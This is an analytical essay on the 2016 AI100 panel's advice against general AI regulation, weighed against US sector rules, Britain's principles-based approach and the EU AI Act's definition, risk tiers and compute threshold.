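# The 2016 AI100 panel's advice against regulating AI in general

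## What the 2016 panel recommended, and why

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people's lives. The first panel's report, published in September 2016, advised governments against regulating AI as a single subject. It recommended that they instead write rules for particular fields, such as medicine or aviation, and hire people who understand the technology.

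A general AI law, which lawyers call "horizontal", applies to AI as such across many sectors. The alternative is sector-specific rules, which the body overseeing a field makes for everyone in it, whether or not they use AI. The European Union has since passed a general AI law, while the United States and Britain have mostly worked sector by sector, so comparing them comes close to testing the panel's advice. The panel described how American law treated AI in 2016, predicted what would come next and recommended what governments should do. The recommendation has to be judged separately from the predictions, because it could hold up even if they failed.

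### The panel and its brief

AI100 grew out of a smaller exercise in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought AI researchers together with scholars of law, philosophy and cognitive science to discuss where the field was heading. The permanent version began in 2014, with an endowment and a standing committee that appoints each panel and sets its question. The committee chose Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the first panel. Most of the sixteen other members worked at universities, including Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The panel also had members from Microsoft Research and from X, a sister company of Google.

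The committee asked how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. Because the subject was city life, the study left out military uses, though the committee said it did not mean to play down their importance. The panel still thought its policy advice would apply to other places and later times. That is a broad claim to base on a study of one kind of city, especially when the advice depends so heavily on how American agencies divide up their work.

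### The argument against regulating "AI" in general

On page 48 of the printed report, the panel wrote that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided". It had just gone through nine kinds of legal issue that AI raises in many settings, including privacy, civil and criminal liability, certification and taxation. The panel noticed that American law dealt with AI one context at a time, even though the same themes recurred across industries. It admitted that it was tempting to create a new institution to gather expertise and set AI standards for all of them, but it rejected the idea.

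Instead of general AI regulation, AI100's panel said that different industries would need their own rules for software that uses AI, to varying degrees and at different times. It also said that governments would need staff who can examine the standards and technology that companies and public bodies produce, and who can write regulations where necessary. The panel presented all this as its consensus but left it out of its three numbered recommendations. Earlier in the same section, it also predicted that the structure of American administrative law made comprehensive treatment of AI unlikely in the near term, a forecast that is easy to confuse with its advice.

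The panel reasoned that rules should be specific to each domain, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one domain to the next.

People need to know whether a law applies to them, and the panel's definition of AI makes that hard. The panel borrowed from Nils Nilsson, a pioneer and historian of the field, who described intelligence as what lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". It put a pocket calculator and a human brain on one spectrum, separated by scale, speed, autonomy and generality, and included thermostats, cruise control and programs that play the board game Go. Nothing on this spectrum marks where a legal line should go. A low threshold would cover thermostat makers, while a high one might miss fairly simple software that decides who gets a loan.

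A statute that relied on the everyday meaning of AI would also stop covering technologies as they succeeded, because people stop calling a technology AI once they get used to it. The panel described this as the "AI effect". Chess is the standard example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, and critics promptly attributed the win to brute force.

All of this shows that a definition is hard to draft, but it doesn't show that nobody should try. Sector-specific rules have the same problem, even when they cover a single product. Calo described an example in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014). In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence takes the place of a human operator. Crash-avoidance systems in ordinary cars do that for a moment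 whenever they brake, so the law would have put heavy obligations on cars already on sale. Nevada had to repeal it and write a new definition.

The premise about domains carries more of the weight. AI100's panel backed it with a description of who already did what in the United States:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated medical devices that use AI, and did so aggressively in the panel's view, down to the software engineering practices of the manufacturer.
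- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled drones. It required the operator to keep the drone in sight, ruled out full autonomy and kept drones away from airports.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covered AI products for consumers.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covered AI in financial markets, for example in high-frequency trading.

These bodies deal with different risks, such as a drone falling on someone or a trading algorithm disrupting a market. The panel found similar variety in its eight domains. In transport the difficulty was building safe and reliable hardware, in healthcare and education it was working smoothly with human experts, and in policing it was winning public trust. One set of requirements would suit most of these uses badly. This variety is a good argument against uniform rules, but a weaker one against a general AI law, because a single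 statute can set different duties for different uses.

### What the panel took for granted

The argument from domains works only if each AI system belongs to a domain. In 2016 the panel thought that AI systems did, since none of the approaches it had considered amounted to a "general purpose" AI, and each application needed years of focused research and its own careful construction. The medical regulator can deal with a program that only reads X-rays. But a general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products, so it does not belong to a single sector. The European Union later had to provide for such models in its law.

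The panel also expected advances to arrive gradually, which would give regulators time to adapt their rules one field after another. But it acknowledged that small improvements in technique, computing power or data might occasionally lead to "game-changing applications".

Finally, the panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. This finding bears on the legal argument. The FDA guards against bad medical devices and the FAA against collisions, but no sector regulator in particular would be responsible for a danger that came from the technology itself, regardless of its use. The panel did not have to say who would handle such a danger, because it did not believe one was close.

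These judgements were about the technology of 2016, and the panel did not claim to foresee its later effects clearly. It asked governments to keep re-evaluating their policies against evidence from systems in use.

### The evidence from privacy law

AI100's panel relied on one empirical study of privacy for its advice on how to regulate. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, had compared how companies protect personal data in the United States and four European countries. According to the panel, the strict and detailed rules of Spain and France led to a "compliance mentality", in which firms concentrated on avoiding fines and gave little thought to designing products that protect privacy. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement. Companies there built up professional privacy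 staff, dealt with outside critics and raised privacy with their boards. The panel hoped that AI regulators could bring about a similar response from companies.

Bamberger and Mulligan relied mainly on interviews. They asked regulators, academics, lawyers, journalists and others which corporate privacy officers led the field, then interviewed those officers. Their *Privacy in Europe* (2013) gave the first European results, covering Germany, Spain and France. By then they had held more than sixty interviews on the two continents and had read companies' organisational charts and internal process documents. The initial interviews lasted from an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours. The finished book, which the panel cited, added Britain, and the two told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that the total had passed a hundred interviews.

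The American interviews suggest why vague law might work. Where the law spelled out each step, a company could follow the steps and do no more. The American statutes left so much open that senior managers could not tell what a good privacy programme looked like, so they deferred to their privacy officers. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and let the officer decide what that meant. This discretion gave privacy officers standing inside the firm, which they used to get privacy considered while products were still being designed.

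Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledged that they had picked recognised leaders, mostly at large corporations, and that their method was not meant to produce findings about firms in general. They called the lessons of the 2013 article tentative. The five countries also differ in much besides the detail of their rules, and they treated law as one influence among several. For the United States, they listed the press, campaign groups, an active FTC and state laws that make companies disclose data breaches. They told Solove that British firms lagged too, but the panel's summary leaves Britain out.

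A more basic problem with this argument is that the study compares styles of rule, while the panel's question was whether rules should be general or sector-specific. German companies worked under data protection law that covered the whole economy, within the same European directive that bound France and Spain. American companies worked under a patchwork of separate statutes. Both Germany and the United States did well in the study. Bamberger and Mulligan even credited European restrictions on sending data abroad with helping to improve practice in American firms. So the study gives some support to broad duties backed by transparency and enforcement, all of which a general AI law could contain.

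Mulligan was also a member of AI100's standing committee, which set the panel's charge. Her name is in the list at the front of the report, but the panel did not mention the connection where it discussed her work. The privacy research was funded by Nokia and Intel, among others, including foundations and university centres. These connections do not discredit the finding, but it was the panel's only empirical support.

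### What the panel asked governments to do

The three formal recommendations of AI100's panel are milder than the "misguided" sentence, and nobody has to accept that sentence to agree with them.

The first was that governments at every level should build up technical expertise in AI. The panel had two opposite mistakes in mind. Officials who cannot assess a system's safety may refuse a promising application, or they may take the industry's word and approve a sensitive one that nobody has properly checked. (How far governments have acquired that expertise is clearest from the American record since 2023.)

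Next, the panel wanted governments to remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. It named two federal laws, the anti-hacking Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids getting around digital locks. Under some readings of these laws, an academic or journalist who took apart a company's AI system to see how it worked might be breaking them. The panel considered such research critical to holding AI systems accountable. Last, it recommended more public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society.

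The panel expected AI's widespread effects to call for new or retooled laws, and it predicted that some established regimes would need to be "fundamentally reconfigured". It objected to "more" or "stricter" regulation as an aim in itself and complained of overbearing regulatory obstacles in healthcare, but it did not oppose binding rules as such. The report's opening overview can suggest otherwise, because it warns, "Inappropriate regulatory activity would be a tragic mistake." In the fuller discussion, the tragic mistake is public opposition to useful technology, fed by scare-mongering and misunderstanding.

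Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, soon combined the two attitudes. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), he and Amitai Etzioni quoted the "misguided" sentence approvingly, but also called it sensible to pause the development of autonomous weapons until nations agree on limits. They opposed restraining AI research across the board. Regulating AI in general could mean that, or it could mean a law on the uses of AI in many sectors, and the panel's wording does not separate the two.

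The panel also identified a case that its own approach could not settle. Programmers assemble modern software from ready-made components, often from several suppliers, and most components have no particular application. The same image-recognition code might be used in both a photo album and a tumour scanner. The FDA can require strict engineering practices from the firm that makes the scanner, but it is unclear whether the component's developers should have to meet that standard too. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every such developer to the rules for the most critical and rarest uses, but it also thought it unwise to allow unregulated components in safety-critical products. It called the trade-off difficult and said that regulators would, at a minimum, need more expertise. The panel stated the problem fairly, but its argument is incomplete, because rules written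 for each domain don't settle how to regulate a component that can be used in any of them.

### Two proposals for an AI agency

Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, had started from the same difficulty a few months earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) reviewed the available definitions of AI and found none suitable for regulation. Defining AI by its pursuit of goals replaces one obscure term with another. Defining it by rational action includes harmless chess programs but excludes programs that are dangerous because they behave irrationally. For his own article, Scherer used a definition that he admitted was circular.

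He nevertheless proposed a general law, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Under it, a new agency of specialists would define AI, review the definition periodically and submit it to the legislature for approval. The agency would also test AI systems and certify the safe ones. It could not ban anything, but the rules for lawsuits would give makers and sellers a reason to seek certification. If a certified system did harm, the victim would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, its makers and sellers would be liable without proof of fault. The victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that party would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

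Scherer's scheme partly meets both of the panel's objections. An agency can revise a definition more easily than a legislature can. The agency could also account for differences between domains by certifying a system only for certain settings, and by running a shorter procedure when a developer wanted to move it from, say, road vehicles to aircraft. Scherer's liability rule would cover reused components, because it would reach everyone in the chain of development. That would be harsh on someone who wrote a small piece of code and never knew where it went. Another weakness is that somebody still has to write the definition, and a company's exposure to strict liability would depend on it.

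The disagreement rests on a factual question, whether AI systems have enough in common to be worth regulating together. Scherer thought they did because, whatever the sector, they act in ways their designers cannot foresee, people may lose control of them, and scattered teams can build them without regulators noticing. The panel saw the AI of 2016 mostly as separate tools.

Calo stood somewhere between the two. In his 2014 Brookings paper, he criticized a "hopelessly piecemeal" approach in which agencies learned little from one another. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, for instance, the road safety regulator lacked the skill to examine the cars' software and had to ask NASA to do it. Calo proposed a small federal commission of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislators and courts on robotics and AI, and to direct money to basic research. He did not want it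 to enforce anything, and wrote that a general enforcement regime so early in the technology's life would be highly undesirable.

The panel, which Calo joined after writing his paper, agreed with him that regulators need expertise and cited the paper in a footnote to its remarks on that need. It called for the expertise but did not call for the commission he had proposed. Calo wanted the expertise in one place partly so that, if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would already have the "kernel of an agency that could eventually coordinate and regulate the technology".

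## Sector-by-sector policy in practice, and what later AI100 panels said

American policy was already close to the panel's advice in 2016 and stayed close for several years. A month after the panel's report, the White House set out its position in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. The council advised officials to assess the products that use AI. When a manufacturer adds AI to a car or an aircraft, officials should ask which risks that raises and which it lowers. If existing rules already cover a risk, they should first consider whether those rules are good enough or need adapting. Where a rule would slow useful innovation, they should also look for cheaper ways to comply without harming safety or fair competition.

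Its worked examples were self-driving cars and drones. The Department of Transportation was hiring experts, setting up test sites and moving towards performance-based rules, which set the result a vehicle must achieve and leave the design to the maker. It planned to permit more uses as evidence of their safety grew. The AI100 panel had recommended much the same approach.

None of this shows that the panel influenced the White House. The administration had asked for public comments in June 2016, before the panel published, and got 161 responses. The council reported that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. So the panel was probably voicing an opinion already common among people who followed the subject. The officials who introduced the council's report also shared one of the panel's assumptions. They thought it very unlikely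 that machines would match human intelligence across the board within twenty years.

The first Trump administration kept the approach and turned it into instructions for agencies. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal agencies' regulations, issued memorandum M-21-06, with ten principles for regulating AI applications, including public participation, fairness, and weighing costs against benefits. Before writing a rule, agencies were to consider whether sector-specific guidance, a pilot programme or a voluntary standard would do instead. The office also warned against holding AI to an impossibly high standard of safety. It took the same approach as the 2016 panel but was more averse to regulation, since the panel had expected that some regulatory regimes would need rebuilding.

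The memorandum covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specialised tasks. The office left out AI that could perform at a human level across many domains, which it considered more theoretical. It also told agencies to publish plans by May 2021 listing their legal powers over AI and the rules they intended to make. A sector-by-sector policy depends on each agency doing its share of the work, but *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, found no such plan at about 88 percent of the agencies it examined.

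### Medical devices as a test

Medicine gives the panel's advice a favourable test. The FDA had long experience with software and clear legal powers.

The FDA regulates an AI product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI software falls in the middle one. The maker usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. This means that it has the same intended use, and that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The riskiest devices need full approval, normally with clinical evidence. A device with low or moderate risk and no earlier equivalent can go through De Novo classification.

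The FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018. The program checks retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the program correctly identified 87.4 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. A competitor, EyeArt, could then use IDx-DR as the comparison for its own 510(k).

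In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced similar chains of comparison for AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices traced back to ones that contained no AI. In radiology the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, which the researchers considered a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. A regulator that knows its sector well can still be using a test better suited to older products.

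The FDA had a harder problem with software that changes after approval. Ordinarily, a maker has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but a program that its maker retrains every few months would be waiting for review much of the time. The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

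The solution is a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest X-rays and expects to retrain it on images from more hospitals. Its original application describes the planned changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and explains how the company will collect data, retrain the program and test it, including the scores a new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any version that satisfies it without applying again. A change outside the plan may require another application.

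This is good evidence for the panel's advice. The FDA and Congress used the existing system to deal with a problem that AI had made pressing. They did not need a legal definition of AI, because the 2022 provision applies to medical devices in general. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which had about 1,250 entries by July 2025, most of them in radiology. But the legal requirements for a device do not depend on whether it is on that list, so uncertainty about whether a borderline device counts as AI-enabled does little harm.

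However, the process took more than five years from the first proposal to the final guidance, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. A change control plan also suits a company that controls its own model and can say in advance what it will change, but a company that builds a device on someone else's general-purpose model may not know what the supplier will change next.

### The chatbot outside the clinic

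A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without being a medical device. The FDA judges intended use largely from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and the maker of a general chatbot can say it is for writing, coding and conversation. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the new service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

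Congress had separately excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a device, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026 and relaxed its treatment of some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. Because the exclusion is for software that serves health professionals, a product sold to patients for diagnosis can still be a device. A general chatbot that gives the same patients similar answers may fall outside the definition because its maker claims no medical purpose.

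A program's capabilities have less effect on whether it is regulated than one might expect. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested two large language models on clinical scenarios and found that both readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device. Neither model had FDA authorisation for that purpose.

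The FDA could take a broader view of intended use, but it would then face the panel's old problem of shared software components on a much larger scale. If answering medical questions made the whole model a device, its developer might have to meet medical standards for a product that people mostly use to write emails. If it did not, a patient would have less protection when using the chatbot than when using a narrower program that does the same job. The FTC can act against deceptive claims about a chatbot, but that is a different task from checking whether its medical advice is good.

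American law also tended to focus on a system's final use, an approach that AI later made awkward. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* records that the 2016 panel considered whether AI might come under the rules for "critical infrastructure", a category that spans sixteen sectors. The panel noted that the category depends on a system's end use, regardless of who produces the software. Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied to keep their companies out of it, arguing that regulation would slow their product development. The panel expected more interest in regulating such software as infrastructure operators adopted AI.

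### Britain's five principles

Britain chose the sector-by-sector approach more explicitly than the United States did. In a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government declined to create an AI regulator or pass a general AI law. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
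- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

The government described AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than giving it a fixed legal definition. It left regulators to work out what these meant in areas such as medicines or financial services, while a central team would watch for gaps and cross-sector risks. The principles had no statutory force at first, but the government expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed.

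Sector regulators can apply principles only where they have authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that much of the economy had no regulator with a full view of how people used AI. In recruitment, for example, an applicant whom a program unfairly rejects may have rights under equality and data protection law, but no employment regulator oversees the whole process. The government announced £10 million to help regulators prepare, but in May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

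General-purpose models were harder to regulate this way. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government accepted that existing laws and regulators' remits might not deal effectively with the risks of the most capable models, and thought that binding requirements on their developers might eventually be necessary. By then it had founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test such models. The institute gave Britain the technical expertise that the 2016 panel had wanted governments to acquire, but it had no legal power to keep a model off the market. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law followed.

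In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded mainly at the international level. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he asked nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by *Business Quarter* in December 2026, reported that he wanted the international principles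 to come before a British bill.

No sector regulator is responsible for the danger that Burnham described. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's G20 presidency gives it a chance to lead on global guardrails, but that it needs the United States and China on board. Even if they agreed, Britain would still have to decide how to make the principles binding on companies at home. For now it has kept its sector regulators and added a diplomatic campaign for the risks they don't cover.

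### How AI100's own position moved

In 2021, AI100's second panel, under the computer scientist Michael Littman, took up government policy, one of the standing questions that each new panel answers. *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* described AI as "a constellation of capabilities" in diverse domains. It said that this was why the United States regulated AI as separate products, and that the practice also reflected how the American government was organised, which so far matches the 2016 panel's argument.

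But the 2021 panel also thought that a cross-industry approach to more specific issues, such as the use of data, might bring more consistency, though it was "still too early to formulate an informed policy along these lines". This is a modest shift from the first panel's view that general regulation was misguided. The 2021 panel objected only to the timing of cross-industry rules, an objection that could later cease to apply, but the rules it had in mind were much narrower than a law on AI as such.

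The second panel was also less comfortable leaving everything to existing agencies. It could say who was responsible for driverless cars and medical software, but found this much less clear for social media. It also considered some international oversight essential. It doubted that corporate AI principles, which had multiplied since 2015, would achieve much unless they fit with government oversight and enforcement.

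The 2016 panel had expected gradual advances, but five years later its successor wrote that regulators were already struggling and that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly." Most of the later panel's remedies were ways to speed up the existing system. It praised the FDA for studying how to regulate well, and the FAA for running drone test sites that send safety data straight to the agency's rule-makers. The panel also mentioned a proposal for governments to hire private companies as regulators, and it saw promise in rules that concentrate on the riskiest uses. The European Union had already proposed a general law, and the panel called the EU the most active government body in proposing concrete rules.

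The 2021 answer doesn't mention or withdraw the "misguided" passage. AI100 also published an annotated edition of the 2016 report, whose policy section repeats the three formal recommendations and the account of American agencies unchanged.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired its panel of twelve. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The first panel had based its argument on the absence of such tools.

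Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve main takeaways. The panel finds that governance is fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security, with little agreement among countries about where it should go. "Fragmented" here refers at least partly to disagreement between countries, so it is not necessarily a criticism of sector-specific rules. A country could regulate medicine and aviation separately and still sign a treaty on the most dangerous models. Governance is also fragmented within countries. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, describes how the American federal government shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

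The turn towards national security does not fit well with the 2016 approach, in which each civilian agency oversaw the products in its own sector. The first panel left military uses out of its study. The third panel calls military AI a transformative force in active conflicts and cybersecurity a major area of risk, and says that dangers "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It adds that even five years earlier, few people predicted where AI would be in 2026.

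In its twelve takeaways, the panel does not withdraw the 2016 advice or call for a general AI law. This may be partly because its task, as Smith explains, was to compare developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments.

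## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Union passed a general AI law, which the panel had advised against. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed it in April 2021. After three years of negotiation it became *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, usually called the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The drafters dealt fairly well with the panel's objection that risks differ between domains, but rather badly with its objection that AI has no clear definition.

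### The definition

The Commission's first draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, as well as general statistical and optimisation methods. Critics objected that this definition would cover much conventional software, as *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) recounts. The negotiators dropped the list and chose wording close to a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

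The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the Act has seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy and may adapt after its release. It has stated or implied objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Ordinary software meets most of this definition. A payroll program, for example, runs on a machine, serves a purpose and produces figures that change someone's bank balance. The word "may" in the definition makes adaptation optional, so inference has to distinguish AI from other software.

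The OECD's wording already had some support from research. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and compared their answers with 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. In one survey, 98 researchers judged whether six devices used AI, without being given a definition. They mostly agreed, with 93 percent counting Apple's voice assistant Siri, 80 percent counting automated number-plate readers and none counting binoculars. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was the only device that strongly divided them. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, about two thirds preferred definitions based on how well a system reasons or does its task. By contrast, 57 percent of the definitions in the policy documents were based on comparing machines with people. Fifteen of the documents contained advice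 about AI but no definition of it.

Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans draws attention to future machines and away from systems already in use. They noted that city employees in an earlier study had not regarded number-plate readers as AI, so officials might fail to apply an AI law to them. They recommended the OECD definition of the time because it covered existing technology. But agreement on how to classify Siri and binoculars does little to settle whether statistical software counts as AI, and the Act ran into trouble over that question.

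The Commission tried to settle such cases in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines exclude databases, ordinary spreadsheets, sales charts and forecasts that merely project a past average. They also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves and score positions by fixed rules, a description that comes close to Deep Blue. Yet they list search methods among AI techniques and include early expert systems, which apply knowledge that doctors or other specialists have written down. The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system is too basic to count, which makes the panel's "AI effect" part of official guidance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide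 clarity* (2025), called this reasoning bizarre and argued that a system's age should be irrelevant.

The boundary matters a lot in credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Many lenders rely on logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that gives each fact about a borrower a weight and converts the total into a probability of default. A bank can turn the result into a scorecard that fits on a sheet of paper. In an example from Poretschkin and Naeven, a monthly income below 3,000 lowers the applicant's score by 4 points, and a record of two or more payments at least 30 days late lowers it by 29.

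Commission departments disagreed over whether this was AI, and the dispute delayed the guidelines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. The final text appeared to exclude logistic regression. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that banks had requested this exclusion. The ICCL interprets the passage as excluding only regression that speeds up other calculations, and considers regression that helps make decisions about people to be AI.

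Poretschkin and Naeven tried to make the question more exact by grading how far data shape a system:

- At level 0, people write every rule.
- At level 1, people fix the formula and data only set the numbers in it, as in ordinary regression.
- At level 2, the software also picks among options that people have laid down, such as which facts about a borrower to use.
- At level 3, the software builds the structure itself, for instance by growing a decision tree.
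- At level 4, where large language models belong, it also learns how to represent the information.

They found that levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's test closely, but that the guidelines could support either including or excluding level 1. So two banks with nearly identical scorecards could have different duties because software chose the variables at one and an analyst chose them at the other.

The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, criticised the guidelines at length but doubted that their vagueness mattered much in practice. The Act puts its main duties on a few narrow categories, and a product sophisticated enough to fall into one of them will often be AI by any standard. Outside those categories, classifying a product as AI has little effect, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act.

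This reply is mostly right, and it considerably weakens the panel's objection about definition. A law can work with an imprecise definition if its duties depend on use. Such a law works less well where simple tools make serious decisions, as in credit scoring. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) raises the same concern about rule-based programs that decide who is eligible for a benefit. A wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when the program is simple. A lending law that covered every scoring method would avoid the problem, which is probably the best argument for the panel's approach.

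### Duties that depend on use

The Act sorts AI mainly by what people do with it. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. The next tier is high-risk systems, which the drafters identified with two lists. The first covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second names existing product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI that is such a product or a safety component of one counts as high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic images or text. Hardly any rules apply to spam filters and most other software.

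The drafters therefore partly accepted the panel's point about domains and built it into the lists. But every high-risk system, whether it marks exams or controls a lift, has to meet the same general requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

Suppose three companies build products on the same general-purpose model. The first sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act lists employment as a high-risk use, so the company must examine the tool for bias and other risks, document how it works, design it so that a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The company can assess its own compliance. An employer that buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used.

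The second company's product suggests diagnoses to doctors. It is a medical device under EU law, and most software of that kind needs a check by an independent body, so it is high-risk by the product route. It must meet the same general requirements as the recruitment tool, but the company demonstrates this as part of its medical approval. The third company sells a coding assistant, which is on neither list. At most, the company has transparency duties, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

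An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may also take on the duties of a company that sells a high-risk system. This partly solves the panel's problem of reused components, because the strict duties fall on whoever puts a component to a risky use. Commercial suppliers must also agree to give that company the information and help it needs. But a general chatbot can stay outside the medical rules in Europe, as in America, if its maker declares no medical purpose.

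### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Duties based on how an AI system is used leave open what the developer of the underlying model should do. The Commission's 2021 proposal, like the panel's report, dealt with systems built for particular purposes. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chapter on general-purpose models was added late in the negotiations. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) attributes this addition to pressure that followed the rapid spread of generative AI among the public.

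Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties apply whatever customers later do with the model, so this part of the Act regulates AI in general.

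To identify models with systemic risk, the Act uses a compute threshold, a legal line drawn at the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The line is at 10^25. A rule of thumb gives the total for a particular model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

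6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 used in American rules. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and reach the American one after about 41 trillion.

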